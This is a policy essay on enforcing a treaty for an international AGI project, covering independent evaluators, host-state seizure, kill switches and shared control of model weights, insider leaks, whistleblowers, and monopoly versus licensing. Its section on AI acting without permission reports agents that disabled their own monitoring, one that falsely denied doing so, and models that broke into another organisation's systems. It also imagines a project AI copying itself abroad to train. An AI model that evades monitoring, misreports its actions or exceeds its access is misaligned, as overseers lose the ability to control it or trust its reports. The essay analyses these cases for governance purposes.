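The French article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic couldn't veto METR's conclusions. That is valuable, but a company that can't veto conclusions can still remove the reasons for them, as Anthropic's redactions in November showed. METR responded sensibly by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

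The closest recent parallel to judging a project's conduct from inside is a disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that calling the speed-up about two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

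Only somebody with the private version could have noticed this. METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but it had no power to declare that they had. Anthropic itself declared, in an amended securities filing on 10 November, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

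None of this was a finding of a breach, because crossing a threshold triggers new duties and a company breaks its policy only if it neglects them. METR's review came out 113 days after the date of the models it discussed, which is longer than the 100-day training runs in the earlier examples. An inspector of an AI project would have to report while the model was still in training.

The evaluators also had to take some things on trust. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks in 2025, it used a checklist to ask the company to confirm assumptions that the report's argument depended on. METR could not publish the answers. A treaty could require the project's managers to sign such answers and make a false answer a breach in itself. It would be much easier to prove that an answer was false than that a model was unsafe.

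Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges is right about authority, and a financial auditor would have to meet stricter rules on independence. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of its own progress, so the arrangement has been more useful than Gyges suggests.

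Funding is another weakness. METR worked unpaid, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

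Elected representatives have had less access than METR. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's business committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company couldn't provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December.

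An AI project could refuse a parliament in the same way, and could also claim immunity. The treaty should therefore give a small group of officials from several member countries an automatic right to see the unredacted findings. They could then tell their governments whether the published version was fair, without revealing the project's methods.

### A project with no competitor

Evaluators currently learn a lot by comparing companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in one exercise on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If one company had called this access impossible, METR could have pointed to the other three. A sole developer could say that security prevented such access, and nobody would have a counterexample.

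Comparing developers' models also helps to interpret results. METR's estimate of the speed-up fell when it included models from developers other than Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. If only one project had been building models, METR would not have seen the gap and might not have known there was anything to explain.

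Evaluators would also become more dependent on the project they evaluate. METR can still study OpenAI if it loses access to Anthropic, but if a monopoly project shut METR out, it would have no frontier models to study. METR would therefore have more reason to soften its criticism. A right of access that the project couldn't withdraw would remove most of that pressure.

A developer can also be easier to punish when it has rivals. If a regulator suspends one of four companies, customers can turn to the other three. If the members suspend a monopoly project, they lose their only source of the most advanced AI, their profits fall, and anyone building in secret gains time to catch up. They might refuse to declare a breach even if they privately believed one had happened. One remedy would be to separate the finding of a breach from the penalty, as CIGI does for outside developers, and to set some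 milder penalties in advance. For example, the project might have to halt one training run, replace the managers responsible or repeat a safety test while the rest of its work continued.

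## What if a member government, contractor or employee breaks the rules from inside?

Halting one training run or replacing a few managers works only while the project controls its own buildings, software and staff. The government that hosts its data centres could seize them. Another member could use what it learned to build a rival project, the company hired to train the models could keep a copy, and an engineer could leak the weights. All of them would start with access that Country X never had.

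### A host state takes the data centres

Forethought's plan would put half of the project's computing power in the United States, and the author worries that the American government might take full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI. An open seizure would be easy to prove, because foreign staff would have to leave and the other founders would stop receiving data from the site. A gradual seizure would be harder to judge, because the government might use emergency powers to give its own work priority on the chips while insisting that the project was still running.

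A host can also shut out its partners without sending soldiers. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with a plant in France, and lent $1 billion towards it. After Iran's 1979 revolution, France refused to deliver the enriched uranium that Iran claimed. In a 1991 settlement between the two governments, Iran got its money back but no uranium.

If there were a seizure, the members would vote on enforcement, but the United States could block the vote. Forethought's plan therefore relies on physical safeguards.

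Splitting the sites makes a seizure less valuable. If the United States took its half, a training run that needs the whole project for 100 days would take 200. If the other eight founders shared the rest equally, each would have a sixteenth of the total and would need 1,600 days. The split therefore protects well against Canada or Japan, but less well against the United States, which could add chips owned by American companies. The draft treaty would also allow one other founding country to host the whole second half, and that country could then seize as much as the United States could.

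The next safeguard is to encrypt the weights and divide control of them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method from 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, which is just a very large number *k*. It would then choose five random numbers to make a formula:

*y* = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each of the nine founders would receive one point on this curve. Six points are enough to work out the formula and therefore the key. In the full method, which uses remainders instead of ordinary arithmetic, five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing about the key. The United States would need five other governments to open the model, despite having 52 per cent of the equity.

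The project would still have to decrypt a model to run it, which could let the host country seize a usable copy, but the kill switches could reduce that risk. Suppose the United States seized a site where a model was running, and the leader of another founding country switched the site off. The decrypted copy would disappear from the chips, leaving the United States with only an encrypted copy that it couldn't open alone. This would fail if the United States had already copied the decrypted weights or could override the switch.

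### Who may press the switch?

Forethought doesn't specify whether one founding country's leader could use the kill switches alone, whether a switch would stop one site or all of them, or who could restart the project afterwards. If one leader is enough, New Zealand's prime minister could shut down the only lawful frontier AI project on a suspicion, before anyone had voted or heard the other side.

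Requiring more leaders to agree would prevent some mistakes but make a real takeover harder to stop. Suppose a false report of an American takeover reaches all nine leaders, and each has a 2 per cent chance of acting on it. Suppose also that in a real takeover, each of the other eight has a 30 per cent chance of noticing and acting in time.

| Leaders needed | Chance that a false report stops the project | Chance of stopping a real takeover |
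|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 94% |
| Two | 1.3% | 74% |
| Three | 0.06% | 45% |

These figures assume that the leaders decide independently. If several trusted the same mistaken intelligence agency, the two- and three-leader rules would produce more false shutdowns than the figures show. Requiring two leaders still looks like a sensible compromise, especially if the treaty also guaranteed a hearing within days of any shutdown.

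A shutdown switch in Berlin or Canberra would need some connection to the data centre, which attackers might also use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) rules out remote shutdown for this reason. Its plan is for a project run by the US government alone, with data centres cut off from outside networks. The President would order a pause through a designated person inside. In an international project, a host that seized the site could remove that person.

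Forethought's author doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches and mentions a milder version. Each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could decide alone to destroy them at any time if it thought other countries were breaking the agreement. If a founder did this by mistake, the project would lose only that founder's chips, but a host that seized the rest could carry on with them.

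Forethought's draft treaty mentions neither kill switches nor divided weights, so a leader who used a switch would have no clause to rely on. General treaty law would help somewhat, because the Vienna Convention can entitle parties to suspend a treaty after another party's serious breach. They must normally give three months' notice, but can act sooner in cases of special urgency. They don't need a court to confirm the breach first, though they risk being in breach themselves if they are wrong.

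### A member with a second programme

A member government could use what its citizens learned at the project's data centres in a secret programme at home, without interfering with the data centres themselves. Investigators would look for chips and electricity use, as they did in Country X, and would also have the project's records of who had access to each method. If a dozen people who knew the same secret left for one government laboratory, that would be a good lead, but it wouldn't prove much, because people change jobs for ordinary reasons and two teams can discover the same method independently.

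Under Forethought's draft, a member that trains a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without approval is in breach, so investigators wouldn't need to prove where its knowledge came from. But the draft doesn't forbid a member from using one of the project's more efficient methods in a run below that limit. A better rule would require permission for any outside use of the project's unpublished methods, however small the run.

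Hausenloy and colleagues would limit the research that governments could take from MAGIC. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries, and most countries would join the ban without taking part in the most advanced work. This would make a second programme harder to start, but it would also leave those governments less able to judge whether MAGIC was keeping its promises.

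Governments may disagree about whether an act is a breach even when the facts are public. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada disagreed, suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, without a ruling from any international body.

Forethought's draft is also unclear about what a guilty member would lose. Members may vote to exclude a potential member, but the draft has no procedure for expelling an existing one. Good standing seems to be a status for non-members, although one sentence refers to "members that are not in good standing", which may be a slip. A member that hosted some of the data centres could respond to a penalty by seizing them, which would give other members a strong reason not to accuse it.

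### The company that builds the models

The project in Forethought's plan would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its AI. A company that secretly kept a copy of a model would be taking the project's property and presumably breaking its contract. The plan doesn't specify who would hear the case. International organisations usually send contract disputes to arbitration, because national courts often can't hear claims against them. Arbitrators could decide whether the company had kept the copy, but they probably couldn't rule on whether its home government had broken the treaty.

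The project could keep an inventory of copies of its models and a record of everyone who opened them. Investigators could also compare a contractor's later products with the project's models, but a resemblance would be weak evidence if the same engineers had worked on both. The contract should therefore list the models and methods the contractor had when the contract began.

A company might also build a model that secretly favours one government. Forethought's draft would let members constrain the AI's values, for example to prevent loyalty to any single country or person. But even if the company complied with every test the members knew how to run, they might still be uncertain about the model.

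The company may also have little choice. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US government may be able to use the Defense Production Act to make private companies accept national defence contracts. If Washington ordered an American contractor to put military work ahead of the project's, the company might have to break either its contract or American law. The United States would be the more serious offender, but a contract dispute with the company wouldn't establish that. The contract should at least require the company to tell the other founders about such orders, where its home country's law allows.

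Euratom, the European atomic energy community, is an international body that can act directly against a company. Its treaty allows the European Commission to warn a company that breaks the rules on nuclear material, withdraw assistance, place it under outside administration for up to four months or take away its material. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration, and the European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993. An AI treaty could also allow outside administration, which lets necessary work continue under new managers. Under Forethought's draft, by contrast, choosing which company to hire is a major decision, so members might need two-thirds of the votes to replace a company.

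### An employee with access

Access records and security cameras can make an employee easier to investigate than a government. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI found the device about two days after it was installed, and cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege contact with the Saudi royal family. No court has ruled on these allegations.

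If investigators in a similar case proved that a foreign government had directed the employee, that government could be responsible as well. Forethought's draft doesn't specify whether spying is the kind of aggressive action that would cause a non-member to lose its good standing.

National courts can punish such thefts. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI secrets for China's benefit. The trial took 11 days but ended nearly two years after Ding's arrest. A conviction can't bring back leaked weights, so prevention matters more than punishment.

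Hausenloy and colleagues rely heavily on prevention. MAGIC's scientists would undergo strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and they would work in separate groups so that few people knew everything. They could go to prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't say which court would try them.

The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, is a poor example of secrets staying secret, though Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb. Decrypted Soviet messages led investigators to Fuchs, but they didn't want to reveal the messages in court, so the case rested on his confession. He was convicted in March 1950, six months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

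If MAGIC followed the usual rules for international organisations, its staff would have functional immunity, which protects them from national courts for acts they perform as part of their job. This immunity would not normally cover stealing model weights. Starting an unapproved training run is a harder case, because starting runs may be part of an engineer's job.

The organisation can waive this immunity. Under the UN's 1946 convention, the Secretary-General must do so when immunity would impede justice and a waiver wouldn't harm the UN's interests. In August 2005 Kofi Annan waived it for Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer, who pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering in New York the same day. An AI project's director might be less willing to waive it for an engineer if the director had secretly encouraged the engineer's unauthorised training run. The treaty should therefore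 let an outside judge decide. Member states would also have to make unauthorised training a crime under their own laws, since the project would have no criminal court.

The project could discipline or dismiss the engineer without waiting for a prosecution. The engineer could appeal a dismissal to an administrative tribunal, such as the International Labour Organization's, which hears complaints from the staff of CERN and many other organisations. The tribunal could cancel the dismissal or award compensation, but it couldn't convict anyone. The engineer might win only because the project had followed the wrong procedure.

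Most engineers in Forethought's plan would probably work for the contracted companies. They would usually have neither functional immunity nor access to the tribunal, so their rights would depend on their contracts and national law. Two people who started the same unapproved run could therefore face very different proceedings.

### Reporting from inside

An employee may be the first to notice that a host is preparing to seize the project or that the project's managers are ignoring a failed safety test. Under MAGIC's rules, the employee might go to prison for telling an outside inspector, because the proposal has no exception for reporting a breach.

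Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal offers much more protection. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated contact, but would have to justify the halt to internal compliance and risk teams, perhaps within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. An unscrupulous employee could use this power to delay the project, but needing senior approval after an hour would limit the damage.

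For urgent warnings, the project would copy a US government system called CRITIC. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff with less urgent concerns could use a dissent channel, modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people, ideally outside the employee's chain of command, would review the complaint. The employee could stay anonymous by using a representative, and could appeal.

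Whistleblowers, including those working for contractors, would also have legal protection. Current American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger may be hard to prove before an AI system has done any harm. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A special inspector general could check whether the project was following its safety rules.

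These ideas would need changes in an international project. Hastings-Woodhouse relies on Congress to give the board its powers, and American law wouldn't protect a whistleblower in the Netherlands or Japan. The treaty itself would have to protect whistleblowers and let staff report to inspectors from outside their own country.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the rules need to be precise. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

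Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Both sides could be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needs. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed.

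An AI treaty could prevent much of this uncertainty by listing what staff may always tell inspectors. If the project thought someone had disclosed too much, it could suspend that person's access to secrets, but an outside panel would have to approve a dismissal. The panel could see the disputed material, and the same rules should cover contractors' employees.

### When an AI system acts without permission

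AI agents, as well as employees and managers, may have access to the project's controls. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from October. One agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while making a repair. Another removed a monitoring tool while moving a program and falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both had treated routine coding instructions as permission to make these changes. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

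OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports that several models gained internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered another organisation's systems. OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, and METR and Redwood Research examined the incident separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company found failures in a long-running model during internal use, paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited access. That was a sensible response, but OpenAI both developed the model and decided when it was safe to resume using it.

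Current law doesn't treat an AI system as a party that can breach a treaty, so responsibility has to be traced to people or institutions. The International Law Commission's articles hold an organisation responsible for its agents' official acts, even when those agents disobey instructions. An agent can be any "person or entity" that helps carry out the organisation's functions. A judge might apply this definition to an AI system, although the drafters were thinking of people and institutions. If the judge treated the system as equipment instead, the project might be in breach only if it had been careless.

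The project should be responsible for everything its AI systems do, and how careful it was should affect only the penalty. If a breach required proof of carelessness, a project that didn't understand its own models could defend itself by saying that nobody had foreseen what they would do. Failing to report an incident promptly should be a separate breach. Records of the systems' activity should go to inspectors outside the project, and the systems should be unable to change them, since an agent may give a false account of what it did. These records would also help show whether a person or an AI system had started an unapproved run.

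Suppose the project's AI copied itself to Country X's data centre and began a training run above the limit. X wouldn't have "tried" to train anything, so it should keep its good standing under Forethought's draft, at least until it discovered the run and let it continue. The project would probably have broken its own safety policy. X could also accuse the members of breaking their promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and they could answer that nobody had used the AI.

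## Is a breach easier to judge under a monopoly than with several licensed developers?

Leaks, seizures and disobedient AI agents would also be problems if several companies held licences to train the largest models. A monopoly makes it easier to judge whether an outsider has broken the rules, but not whether the permitted developer is behaving safely. It also gives outsiders more reason to cheat.

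### Rules, sites, motives and checks

A company in Country X that trained above the limit without permission would break a simple rule under either system. The rules differ for companies that have permission. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework for American legislation, shows what a rule for several developers might look like. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The law would therefore not cover a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by a company with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget, and a judge would need the company's accounts to know that.

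Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop or discourage the companies covered by its proposal from releasing any model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Two experts could read the same test results and disagree about whether a risk is significant. Under a monopoly, judges don't have to settle that question when the suspect is an outsider, but somebody still has to settle it for the project's own models.

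A monopoly also removes only part of the inspection work. Suppose the world has 500 large sites, and that six licensed developers would have four each, while a joint project would have ten in total. Inspectors would need to watch 24 sites closely under licensing and ten under the monopoly. They would also have to check that nobody was hiding a training run at any of the other sites, of which there would be 476 under licensing and 490 under the monopoly.

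Close inspection takes more work per site, but probably not an impossible amount. METR's study of Anthropic needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, so similar studies of six companies at once would need 15. Even a hundred times that, or 1,500 people, would be only slightly more than the 1,400 regulators at the US Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, though finding that many qualified people would be hard.

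The motive to cheat depends partly on what a country can do lawfully. Suppose a secret project is worth *V* to a country if it succeeds, getting caught brings a penalty of *P*, and keeping the rules is worth *L*. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth (1 − *d*)*V* − *dP* on average. The country does better by keeping the rules when *d* exceeds (*V* − *L*) ÷ (*V* + *P*). The table uses made-up values of 100 for *V* and 50 for *P*.

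| What the country gets by keeping the rules | Value (*L*) | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 67% |
| A modest share of the project's benefits | 30 | 47% |
| A licence to do most of what it wants | 80 | 13% |

A monopoly that offers outsiders little therefore needs much better detection than a licensing system does. But licensing can also give companies with close rivals a reason to skip safety tests, and a skipped test is easier to hide than a data centre.

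Licensing several developers makes it easier to check evaluators' work, because evaluators can compare one developer with another. *AI 2040* would take this much further. Its main mechanism, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, is roughly that everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run. Governments that disliked what they saw could then discuss a ban. A monopoly could hardly copy this, because it keeps its methods secret to stop anyone else from using them.

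A single project would have to rely more on internal checks. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralised project have specialised auditors in addition to ordinary government oversight. A separate team, independent of the people managing the risks, would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development. Those estimates would be valuable, but unless the treaty prevented it, the project's leaders could cut the team's budget or access if they disliked the numbers.

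### The case for one developer, and the objections

Supporters of a monopoly care more about how the permitted developer would behave than about how easily judges could spot a breach. They mainly argue that a sole developer has nobody to race against. Licence conditions could slow several companies at once, but each would still have a reason to push against the conditions. Forethought adds that a sole developer could ban particularly dangerous uses of AI outright and prioritise uses with less economic or military value.

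The most serious practical objection is that exclusion may push capable states into secret programmes. Bostrom (2025) suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a country like China might pursue its own AGI for fear of depending on another country's technology, even if it owned a large stake in an American project and trusted American promises about property rights. He also notes that a jointly run project would have to deal with competing commercial and national projects.

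Forethought's reply is to share the benefits. Under its draft, countries in good standing would get profits, access to models and a fair share of "newly-valuable resources". According to a comment on Forethought's Intelsat study, countries inside the project would no longer have a reason to develop frontier AI themselves. That is probably true of countries that could never have built AGI alone. But a country with a real chance of building it would notice that the members could vote to take the benefits away.

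A single developer also concentrates power, which Forethought's author lists among the main reasons for hesitating over the plan. To address this, the author proposes dividing control among democracies, arguing that a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian because each member would fear the others and insist on checks.

Forethought's draft treaty is also meant to be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members used a similar deadline to weaken their monopoly. But the draft doesn't specify what happens if members can't agree on permanent terms, and the United States could block any amendment with its planned 52 per cent of the votes, so the temporary terms might continue. Five years could also be far too long if AI were rapidly speeding up its own development. Licensing would spread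 power more widely, but only while the developers stayed fairly close in capability.

Another objection is that nobody should have an exemption. People support a compute limit because they don't know how to build AGI safely, and an international institution doesn't know either. If training above the limit is safe, governments will want to do it for their own important projects, and if nobody can be sure it's safe, it isn't safe for MAGIC either. The public may also find a ban without exceptions easier to accept than one that lets a select group continue. The compute-cap treaty that Miotti drafted doesn't mention an exemption for MAGIC, so on a literal reading MAGIC would breach it with its first run above the cap.

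One reply is to let the project go further than anyone else but ban everyone, including the project, from the most dangerous level, as CIGI's design does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes Tolga Bilge's proposal for a version with numerical limits. A joint laboratory would have a monopoly on training above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A breach of the upper limit would be simple to judge, because no developer could claim to have permission. But xAI's Grok 4 has already used about 20 times as much compute as the upper limit allows, so even the laboratory would be forbidden from repeating runs that companies have already done.

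A closed tier only partly answers the objection, because the laboratory could still build something dangerous just below that tier. If the objection is sound, it supports a limit that applies to everybody rather than licensing, which exempts several developers instead of one.

### A global project as the way out of a ban

Countries that had agreed on such a limit would eventually have to decide when to raise it. MIRI's draft treaty lists several conditions for ending its restrictions, including a globally monitored AI project that "proceeds with due caution". Finke's July 2026 paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assesses this condition against four criteria and compares it with others, such as progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI.

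| Criterion, most important first | Global project | Progress in preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: does meeting the condition mean the risks are under control? | Medium | High |
| Sovereignty: do states keep control of their own affairs? | Low | Medium |
| Verifiability: can everyone tell when the condition is met? | High | Medium |
| Precedent: has something similar worked before? | Low | Low |

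The project does well only on verifiability, which Finke ranks third. Setting it up would reduce the risks indirectly, by allowing more spending on safety, and the project would still have to work out when further development was safe. It would also require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any single signatory. Finke thinks governments would rarely want to create it, so the condition for ending the ban might never be met. If that condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

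The high score for verifiability needs some qualification, because judging whether a project was proceeding with "due caution" would be much harder than seeing that it existed. If the project became more powerful than its members, they might be able to detect a breach but not stop it. Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

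### A monopoly over only the most dangerous AI

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower monopoly. It would cover only training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim to produce especially dangerous AI. That means AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train very large models for other purposes. The author particularly wants to encourage AI that helps people forecast events, analyse policy and negotiate agreements, and would be happy for rival countries to have some of these tools too.

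This should weaken the motive to cheat, because companies could make large profits lawfully and countries would gain more from staying within the rules. In the earlier calculation, it raises *L*. But it also makes a breach harder to recognise. Suppose a drug company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a full monopoly, judges would ask how large the run was and whether the project had approved it. Under the narrower one, they might also have to decide what the model was for and what it could do. A model good at programming may help with both drug discovery and AI research.

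Forethought offers two versions. One extends the exception in its draft treaty into a licensing system, in which the project approves large runs by companies that it trusts and can oversee. In the other, nobody needs permission, but training a large model that meaningfully improves such automation is illegal. The author considers this riskier. A breach would also be harder to judge, because a company might not know that it had broken the rule until it tested the finished model.

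The author thinks this is enforceable because so few companies can afford such runs. The project could test each model regularly during training or place supervisors inside the company.

Forethought compares the unclear boundary with financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. The comparison is only partly fair, because courts have had centuries of fraud cases to work out the boundary, and they usually judge fraud after the loss. Those enforcing an AI treaty would have no earlier cases and would need to decide while the model was still training. A reader commenting on the proposal doubts that anyone could draw a bright line around AI that does AI research.

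Another gap arises when somebody else trains a model further, which the author acknowledges as a risk. Suppose the drug company releases its model and another firm uses 10²⁴ FLOP to turn it into an AI researcher. The drug company never aimed to build one, and the second firm's run is far below the threshold, so perhaps neither company would be in breach unless the rule counted both runs together. According to Forethought's overview of the series, the author is uncertain whether the narrower monopoly is technically feasible.

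### Four alternatives

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines four institutions. National regulators would require companies to report large training runs in advance and might later require approval for them. An international agency would check the regulators, and countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also run a joint project, which might eventually absorb the remaining projects, so the plan could end up close to a monopoly.

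Many breaches would be fairly easy to judge under Belfield's plan. A company that failed to report a run would be in breach whatever the run produced, and the agency could examine Country X's laws and inspectors without first proving what its data centre had done. But Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. The plan also assumes progress will continue to depend on enormous computing power, and it would make much less sense if better algorithms changed that.

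Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with no exemption for an international laboratory. A network of national AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it during training. If the institutes found a risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure development paused. The institutes would still have to make difficult judgements about risk, and the British institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe. But a developer that kept working on a model after an order to pause would clearly be in breach, and proving that would be much easier than proving the model was dangerous.

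Each institute might be able to run the most thorough tests only on models from its own country, so other governments would have to trust the American institute's judgement of American companies and the Chinese institute's judgement of Chinese ones. The treaty might therefore use an international body for inspections, but states would remain responsible for enforcing a pause against their own companies.

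Under Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Foreign governments would have votes as shareholders, and could sue in American courts if a company set up to serve a public benefit neglected that mission. Most of the monopoly proposals lack a real court. In the one-company version, governments might restrict competitors' access to chips, but competing wouldn't in itself be a breach. The model therefore avoids having to judge outsiders, but it does little to stop a dangerous project in X unless governments add a separate agreement, which Bostrom allows for.

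In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes American legislation that would keep several companies at the frontier. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, contrasts the 60 to 90 day wait proposed for the law with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

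To enforce a waiting period, evaluators would need not only to count the days but to see how a company used its models internally. The law would also have to define which uses count as helping to build the next model. The plan faces political resistance too, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Even if Congress passed the law, it would not bind a company in Country X. To deal with foreign developers, Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.
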